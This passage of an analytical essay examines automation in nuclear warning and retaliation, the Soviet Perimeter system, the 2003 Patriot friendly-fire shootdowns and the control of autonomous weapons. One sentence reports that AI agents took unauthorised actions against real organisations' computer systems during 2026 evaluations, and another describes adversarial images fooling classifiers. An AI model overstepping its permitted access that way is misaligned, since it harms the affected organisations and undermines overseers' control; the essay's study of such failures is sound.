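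The argument is sound if leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning. The history of Oko shows that they may have to use some of that time to deal with the new system's errors. The Soviet Union built the satellites to gain about 15 minutes, and the 1983 alarm came during those minutes, before the radars could have contradicted it. Faster software helps more when it speeds up the comparison of sensor data than when it speeds up the first alarm.

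Lin offers a way to sort the good uses from the bad. AI in the nuclear forces is less risky when:

- mistakes cost little;
- a similar commercial product exists;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with a known truth;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
- something can contain the worst failure.

Predicting which missile parts will soon wear out does well on this list. Lin's examples of AI that could strengthen human control probably do too: flagging troubling changes in the records of people who handle warheads, and recognising authorised staff by their walk. Judging whether an attack has begun does badly, because an error could be catastrophic, people have only minutes to review the judgement, and they can confirm an attack only when the warheads arrive. Lin considers judgements about an enemy's intentions especially unsuitable for AI.

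He also points out that the danger depends on the kind of weapons a country has. A country that gave up its vulnerable silo-based missiles would have less reason to launch on warning, whatever software raised the alarm.

Keeping a person at the end of the process is not a sufficient safeguard. Lin notes that a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation on a leader's desk would technically satisfy a pledge to keep a human in the loop.

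### AI in nuclear warning by late 2026

No government has publicly confirmed that a machine-learning system now judges whether a nuclear attack is under way. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2026), American early-warning systems are semi-automated, and human operators still interpret their output. Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI in nuclear command and control.

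Evidence of development work is firmer. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi describes both projects, but a plan or a contract does not show that the software is used in nuclear warning.

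The Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, uses stronger language, saying that missile defences, space-based tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter faster and more manoeuvrable threats. This official policy applies to shooting missiles down. Advising a president on retaliation is a different task, though the two may come to share sensors.

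Other proposed uses remain speculative. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise that a faulty sensor had caused an alarm. Shanahan expects AI to enter NC3 systems over the next decade. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 such systems, so AI could enter one through a maintenance program or a communications link, fulfilling his forecast long before any military lets a model assess an attack.

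## The Soviet Perimeter system and automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union's Oko system could only warn of an attack, but its Perimeter system, often known as Dead Hand, could pass on the authority to retaliate if the country's leaders were dead. Perimeter is an example of delegation to machines in nuclear history, although it used fixed rules and no machine learning.

### How Perimeter works, by most accounts

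Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe a sequence that begins when someone switches the system on:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detect one, Perimeter checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
3. If the link is dead, it assumes that the leaders are dead too.
4. It then transfers launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

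Horowitz adds that Perimeter would fire communication rockets to relay the launch order to watch commanders. People therefore make decisions at two points, when a leader turns the system on and when the official in the bunker chooses whether to use the launch authority.

According to Gizmodo, the missiles could launch without any participation by local crews. This is consistent with the sequence above, since the official in the bunker could give an order that bypassed those crews. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, the journalist David Hoffman says that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. He uses the name Dead Hand for that rejected version. Most other writers use it for Perimeter, which may be one reason people think Perimeter needed no human.

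Writers also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. Horowitz reports the disagreement in his 2026 article on strategic stability, but he and Schwartz state elsewhere that Moscow deployed it and that it may still be active in some form. In a Modern War Institute essay, Rehman writes only that Russia has reportedly maintained it.

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of their article, notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave others authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. The American emergency message system delivered a launch order automatically once a person had activated it. Perimeter went further because, once switched on, it could hand over launch authority without a new decision by any top leader.

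Perimeter's trigger was stricter than Oko's. It required signs of an actual explosion and a dead link to the leadership, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, whether from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could meet both conditions if it also cut the link. The official in the bunker would then, much like Savitsky on B-59, be cut off from Moscow and have strong reason to think that a war had begun.

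### Why keep a deterrent secret?

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because its owners haven't told the enemy about it. Hoffman says the United States didn't know about Perimeter either, and this secrecy makes little sense if the Soviet Union built the system to deter the Americans.

The secrecy would make sense if Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, as two Russian sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, say in a *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Zheleznyakov says the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who is warned of an attack will find it hard to wait if they expect to die before giving the order to launch. With Perimeter on, the leader can wait, because retaliation will follow if the warning is true and nothing will happen if it was caused by a flock of geese (Hoffman's example).

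One good argument for automated retaliation is that it gives a person more time to think. This holds only if leaders trust Perimeter enough to wait during an alarm rather than launch, and the evidence for the argument is largely what a few people told journalists years later.

### Threats that nobody can take back

A machine that its owner announces has a different use, which is to make threats more credible. Any nuclear state that threatens another can be suspected of bluffing, since carrying out the threat would bring retaliation. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, which he also illustrated with two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can edge towards the drop, where a slip would kill them both. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering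 wheel out of the window.

Governments have other ways to raise the risk, such as putting weapons on alert or giving launch authority to junior officers. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that somebody can still refuse to launch in these cases. A computer will hold back a launch only if someone has programmed it to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

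Suppose that giving way would do the target of a threat 10 units of harm, and a nuclear strike would do it 100. The target should give way if defiance would raise the chance of a strike by more than ten percentage points. It would therefore defy a human leader who it thinks is 5% likely to carry out the threat, but give way to a machine that is 90% likely to fire. Even a 6% chance that the machine is real and switched on would be enough to make it give way, because the overall chance of a strike would then be just over 10% (0.06 × 90% + 0.94 × 5%).

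But the machine may also fire by mistake. Suppose there is a 3% chance of that even when the target obeys. The target should still give way, but the government that made the threat then faces a 3% risk of nuclear war even though it got everything it asked for. A leader who had kept control could stop the launch after learning of the error. Engineers could add an override, but a target that knew about it would find the threat less believable.

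### How British MPs and the public reacted

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation has this effect on people. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other AI systems will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

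Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that Russia would launch by mistake if NATO held back. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. In the two public studies, each person read one version of the explicit threat, while the MPs read both in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
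|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the non-automated version. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia or more supportive of military spending, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits. The second study left out the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat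 more believable, but they were no longer significantly more willing to give way.

The MPs reversed that pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whichever version they read, but were less willing to cross the line when a computer was in charge. The nine-point drop is a net change of about ten MPs in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down from something so unprecedented. Both explanations are possible, but neither matches the steering-wheel argument, which requires the target to think a strike more likely.

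In the first study, automation increased the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and of an accidental strike by about 13 points if it didn't. Anyone who weighed only those odds would have no added reason to hold back, since automation raised the risk either way. People may still have held back because they assumed Putin would turn the machine off once NATO gave way, or because they were repelled by the idea of a computer launching a nuclear weapon.

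The 2025 version of the article also compares both threats with a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention using nuclear weapons. Most of the effect on the MPs came from making the threat explicit rather than from automating it. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% after the automated one. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, the explicit threat added 0.39 points and automation added a further 0.18.

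The design has other limits. Participants learned from friendly intelligence agencies that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. The automated version also included an extra public announcement by Putin, which may have made the threat sound firmer regardless of the machine. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision themselves. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an essay for a wider audience, summarises the surveys as showing that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down, but only the first public study found both effects.

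### Which states have reason to automate

Horowitz's argument about second-strike capability gives reason to expect that some governments will take this risk and others will avoid it. A state that is confident it can retaliate after any attack gains little from a faster or more persistent machine, and would still have to accept its errors. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour may think the errors worth risking. Horowitz expects highly vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. He attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons partly to its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which leads it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict.

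The Soviet Union had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals when it built Perimeter, so a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate can't depend only on how many warheads would survive an attack. Perimeter addressed the fear that nobody would be left to order a launch. Horowitz's argument still holds if second-strike capability includes the command system.

AI could reduce that confidence if it exposed missile submarines and mobile launchers. A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and use software to detect submarines amid background noise. Task Force Ocean, a programme of the US Office of Naval Research, set out to build ocean datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking. According to Rehman, Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines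 through chokepoints.

Horowitz doubts this will be enough. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, but even there, deploying enough sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. On land, an attacker would have to find and hit launchers across a whole country at once.

Destroying all of a country's mobile launchers would be hard even if each attack were very likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only about an 8% chance of destroying them all (0.95^50) and should expect two or three to survive. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 60%. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a decoy that fools the software once will probably fool it again. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use many decoys that imitate the look, heat and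 radar signature of real equipment. Rehman expects hiders and finders to keep adapting to each other, so any decisive lead may be short-lived and hard to assess.

Even if that uncertainty deters an attacker, it may not reassure the defender, who can't see the attacker's software and has to guess how well it works. A government could therefore automate its retaliation because it fears a tracking system that doesn't work.

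### An American dead hand, and the case that nobody will build one

Some Americans want their own version of Perimeter. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They reasoned that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that an attacker might destroy the American command system before the president could give an order. In their view, a machine that guaranteed retaliation would remove the attacker's hope of success.

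The problem they describe is real. A machine that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, would make a surprise attack on the leadership less attractive without exposing the country to every sensor error, but one that launches on warning would turn a false alarm like the one in 1983 into a war. The United States can also protect its command system by other means, such as letting surviving officers give the launch order, as it did during the Cold War.

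AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision. Its technical reasons, manipulated data and the lack of a real nuclear war to train on, also apply to automated warning. American law also calls for a human in the loop. The commentary puts most weight on politics, arguing that leaders trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed delegating it would face a public outcry, and a dictator would be even less willing to share power.

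On this view, armed forces also do not need AI for the task. They want it to find and hit thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, though a military would probably not advertise such a project.

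These arguments are convincing against a machine that would decide in place of a living president, but much weaker against a dead hand, because a leader who delegates only what should happen after his death gives up no control he could have used. The lack of training data is not an obstacle either, since Perimeter followed rules that engineers could write down.

Horowitz also doubts that dictators would be the least willing to automate nuclear launch. Many distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to launch, and software could reduce the number of people between the ruler and the weapon. He and the AI Frontiers commentary both assume that a dictator wants control. A dictator might well use a machine to carry out his launch orders, because that would increase his control, but keep the decision to launch for himself, because handing it to a machine would take control away from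 him.

### Poseidon and North Korea's 2022 law

Russia has publicly gone furthest toward automated nuclear weapons. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. The vehicle, formerly called Status-6 and now Poseidon, is nuclear-powered and more like a giant torpedo than a submarine. Horowitz says it could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, but that people dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. In August 2026 he and Schwartz listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

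Although Poseidon is uncrewed, Russian officers could still decide when it attacks and leave it only to navigate. But communication under water is difficult, so an order to attack or to stop might never reach a Poseidon waiting off a distant coast. This would be an extreme form of the always/never problem. The United States chose differently for its new nuclear-capable bomber, the B-21. Robin Rand, who then headed the Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016 that the plan was for a crewed aircraft. "I like the man in the loop," he said.

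Horowitz also makes a case for uncrewed nuclear weapons. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if they could stay at sea or in the air for months, because they would be harder to destroy than weapons that must return to base. By his own argument, that confidence could make the country less inclined to automate the launch decision.

North Korea fits his prediction about vulnerable states better than Russia does. Under its 2022 law, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack by hostile forces endangers its nuclear command system. Rehman reads this as a sign of possible interest in full automation, but the passage he quotes doesn't mention a machine, so it could equally describe a standing order to officers.

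North Korea's trigger is much looser than Perimeter's, whether a person or a machine carries out the launch. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion and a lost communications link, whereas North Korea's law requires only that an attack endanger the command system, which a conventional attack could do. South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against the North's nuclear forces, and Rehman asks how better South Korean AI tracking would affect a crisis. Because North Korea published its rule, the rule can deter an attack on the leadership, which the secret Perimeter could not. But if deterrence failed, an attacker who believed the rule would have reason to target the missiles in the same opening strike.

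## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the control of automated weapons

Perimeter has never been used to launch missiles in war, so nobody knows how well its rules would work. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system, by contrast, was used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

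Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, with no machine learning. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control over an autonomous system into prediction and correction. Operators must be able to foresee how the system will behave in the conditions they face, including when it will fail, and to step in when it does. The Patriot crews were badly placed to predict the system's behavior or correct its failures.

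### One minute to decide

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system sent a coded query to the plane's IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponder and got no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

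The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them. The plane's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

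The crew launched the missile themselves, but they had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because tighter criteria or a better radio link might have saved the plane even with a failed transponder.

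### An order that may not have been an order

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a study of the operators' performance, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado's loss, units left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired.

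On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a missile, instead found and hit an F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

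*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's account, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the plane itself for an Iraqi missile. Each one's report made the other two more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also describes the error as a misclassified plane, which is closer to Central Command's version. If the later account is right, the precaution commanders had added caused the launch. If Central Command is right, the agreement among the stations was misleading, much as repeated alerts from one satellite might have misled Petrov.

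### Rules borrowed from a nuclear war

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Its designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because missing a warhead would do far more harm than wasting an interceptor.

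Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. American batteries mistakenly shot down two of these aircraft, roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But the batteries made only 11 engagements, so 18% were against friendly aircraft. The error rate per observation is unknown, because many flights may never have come near a Patriot, while a battery could observe others repeatedly. As with missile warning, a low rate of false alarms can still produce a large share of wrong decisions when real attacks are rare.

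The crews were poorly prepared to catch these errors. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the operators' other skills deteriorate. Army tests had already shown that the software misclassified targets, but according to Hawley, the training did not include this information. He had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. In his view, an automated weapon is in practice fully automated if its crew is inadequately trained.

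More training would not solve the whole problem, because people are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

In December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had improved Patriot with changes to hardware, software and tactics. These also encouraged crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

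### Correct data, wrong reading

A crew can also make a fatal mistake when its computer is largely right. On 3 July 1988, during a clash with Iranian patrol boats, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system showed an aircraft flying slowly and climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the crew misread the data and concluded that the plane was descending towards them at fighter speed.

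According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout, but people in the control room of the American warship *Vincennes* reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another American warship, the *Sides*, identified the plane as non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The official report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, says that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. People who expected an attack seem to have interpreted the data as confirming one.

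Software that checked whether the aircraft was climbing might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, but the Tornado was shot down because it met simple checks that were too broad. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the general point that automation can reduce human error while adding new kinds of mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines both cases as part of a wider shift in air defence, in which operators have moved from actively controlling weapons to passively supervising them. Its title fits the Tornado case, where a person gave the final approval but had little independent information to base it on.

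### Locks, keys and storage

Nuclear forces protect their weapons with controls that don't depend on one operator's judgement. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code, which higher command can withhold. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and launching a land-based missile takes officers acting together. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both keys.

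Storing warheads or their nuclear material separately adds another barrier to unauthorized use. Early American bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion until a crew inserted a capsule of nuclear material, and for several years a civilian agency kept custody of the capsules. China long kept most of its warheads in central storage, away from its missiles. A rogue officer there would have had to obtain a warhead and attach it to a missile before he could use a stolen launch code.

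These measures help ensure that weapons are never used by accident or without authority, but they make it somewhat less certain that the weapons will always work when ordered, and armed forces have sometimes resisted them for that reason. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

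An air-defence battery has much less time for such barriers. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Like a nuclear lock, the rule meant that crews needed permission from elsewhere to fire. Hawley says that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

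### The crash at Thule

Nuclear safeguards have failed too. On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out aboard an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule Air Base in Greenland, after a crew member put foam cushions by a heating vent. One of the seven men aboard died. The plane crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. The bombs were designed not to produce a nuclear explosion in such an accident, and none did.

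In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the bomber's crew was watching the base's early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a communications link had merely failed. But if the burning plane had hit the radar, both would have gone silent together, as they might have in a real attack, so a flight meant to guard against false alarms could have caused one.

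Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare two theories of safety. The first holds that a well-run organisation can make accidents extremely rare through backups, training and learning from mistakes. The second, the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", holds that in a system with many interacting parts and little slack between them, some unforeseen combination of failures will eventually cause an accident. Backups add parts and therefore more possible combinations of failures. They can also make people careless, because each person assumes that someone else will catch any error.

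Sagan found that the close calls fitted Perrow's theory better. Defenders of the first theory can fairly reply that no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. The record supports both claims. The barriers have held so far, but sometimes by a smaller margin than their designers planned, and they have occasionally created new dangers.

Hawley applies Perrow's term to the Patriot shootdowns. The stakes of a Patriot shot and a bomber crash differ enormously, but software can repeat an error far more easily than a bomber crew can repeat a crash. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it. Suppose a faulty weapon fires every ten seconds and its operator needs a minute to notice and stop it, so it fires six times. If 50 such weapons run the same software in the same conditions, they fire 300 times. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot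 gives its operator a chance to stop it after the first.

### Why learning systems are harder to predict

After the Tornado's loss, investigators could examine Patriot's classification criteria and see that they were too broad, but a machine-learning classifier has no comparable list of rules to examine. In an interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes a weapon that flies to an area and compares what its sensors detect with a learned image of a target, such as a Russian tank. Its designers can measure how often it recognises tanks in their test pictures, but that rate is a much weaker guide to how accurately it will classify a tank under snow, or a Soviet-designed tank that the Ukrainian army is driving.

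An enemy will also search for such gaps. Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier misclassify it. The same altered picture often fooled classifiers trained on different data. A commander who relies on several models to check each other may therefore have less protection than the number of models suggests.

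A classifier's mistakes are harder to fix when people can't see how it made them. Investigators may know that it mistook an ambulance for a tank without knowing which feature misled it, so they can't tell which other vehicles it might misidentify. Engineers can retrain it with pictures of ambulances, but this may introduce errors on vehicles it used to recognise. After an update, earlier test results and the crew's experience are less reliable guides to its behaviour.

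Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the radio link works, make more than a billion combinations, and trying them all at one test a second would take 34 years. Another side's algorithm adds conditions that the testers cannot list. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations' computer systems during evaluations.

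### Predictable effects and predictable behaviour

It is sometimes possible to predict a weapon's effects without being able to predict whether anyone will use it. Physicists know the yield of a nuclear bomb well once it has been tested, although they have been wrong about untested ones. They expected the Castle Bravo test in 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. No comparable measurement can show whether a president would use the bomb. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy's advisers could predict what a warhead would do to a city far better than they could predict what Khrushchev would do next.

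An autonomous weapon also depends on a human decision, since a commander has to release it, but it then selects its own target. This adds another source of unpredictability to the human one. Its owner can restrict it to a small area for a short time, and Scharre accepts that this may make the risk of very simple weapons manageable. But tighter restrictions are likely to make the autonomy less militarily useful.

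### Do militaries have enough reason to be careful?

Horowitz is less worried about rogue weapons. He expects militaries to be careful with them, as with warning software, because they want systems that work and their own people's lives depend on their weapons. He thinks an American drone swarm is unlikely to be badly unreliable because the Pentagon is conservative and tests its weapons. A person would also have to activate the swarm and would be accountable if it went wrong.

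The incentive is real, and both the Army and the Air Force acted after the 2003 shootdowns. But the Army had the same incentive before the war, when tests had shown the problem and a psychologist was warning about it. Patriot's success in stopping the missiles it engaged helped to conceal how poorly it met the "never" half of the always/never problem. In Hawley's view, success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had already made the Army complacent.

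Testing for very rare errors is also difficult. If a weapon passes n independent trials without an error, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below one in 20,000, they would need about 60,000 trials without an error, and the result would hold only in conditions like those of the trials.

Accountability was weak in all three shootdowns. Central Command disciplined nobody for the two in 2003, although Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand over the F/A-18. The memorandum approving the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) calls for withdrawing an administrative censure. Leniency may have been fair to people who followed their training under great pressure. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the crews responsible. But if crews are excused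 because they followed their training, somebody must be accountable for that training, or the threat of punishment will do little to improve the weapon.

The main American written safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which governs how the Pentagon develops and fields autonomous weapons. Separate rules based on the laws of war cover a commander's decision to use force. Horowitz recalls in War on the Rocks that people misunderstood the 2012 version of the directive. Some advocacy groups thought the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many officials thought the Pentagon had banned them. His office rewrote the directive under President Biden. It requires realistic testing, including new tests after changes to a weapon's software. It also exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode serves much the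 same purpose.

The update ordered in June 2026 may change the directive's requirements. Even if they stay the same, their effect will depend on how officials apply them. Hawley says that an older requirement for "positive human control" over Patriot had little effect because officials were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) see the same problem in newer weapons, writing in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human in the loop" increasingly means someone who presses a button with little insight into what the weapon is doing.

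### When the supplier has a say

Private contractors helped design and build American nuclear weapons, but the government owned the warheads and decided how to use them. Suppliers of AI models can keep more influence over how their products are used. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its technology. Anthropic objected to using language models in "fully autonomous weapons" because it considered the models too unreliable, though it did not oppose autonomous weapons in general.

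Horowitz agrees with the company about the technology but thinks the dispute was unnecessary, because as far as he knows the Pentagon was not trying to build such weapons with language models. Schneider suspects that domestic surveillance was the larger obstacle. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that a company can stop the Pentagon from getting a weapon it wants. It better supports the claim that governments and suppliers now argue over the limits of military AI through contract terms.

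A supplier's control over its model depends partly on where the model runs. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but has much less power over a copy that the military already holds. An autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link, so a model available only through the cloud can't control it. That model could still help commanders plan an attack. Horowitz worries more about that use than about a rogue swarm, because the rules and training that restrain soldiers in the field may not apply to the senior leaders reading the software's advice.

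## Drones in confrontations involving nuclear-armed states

When an enemy destroys an uncrewed weapon, the government that owns it loses equipment but no crew. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump was ready to strike three Iranian sites that night, but called the attack off.

The next day Trump explained that a general had told him about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", according to DW. The United States replied with a cyberattack instead. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) also cites Trump's remark that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference".

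Trump tweeted that he had stopped the strike with ten minutes to spare, but then told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. Shear, Cooper and Schmitt, in *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’*, found it unclear why he would have received the casualty estimate so late. Even by his own account, the loss of an uncrewed aircraft brought the United States and Iran close to an exchange of fire.

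Iran said it had chosen not to shoot down a Navy P-8 plane flying nearby with 35 people aboard, according to WOAI (2019), a Texas radio station. If that is true, the drone's lack of a crew made it easier for Trump to show restraint, but it also made it safer for Iran to shoot the drone down.

### Seven teams and a downed plane

No one can test how the June 2019 incident would have gone with a pilot in the aircraft. The closest real-world comparison is from 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October and a crewed Russian jet in November. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone, but after losing the jet it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames that varied only the type of aircraft.

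He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four all died.

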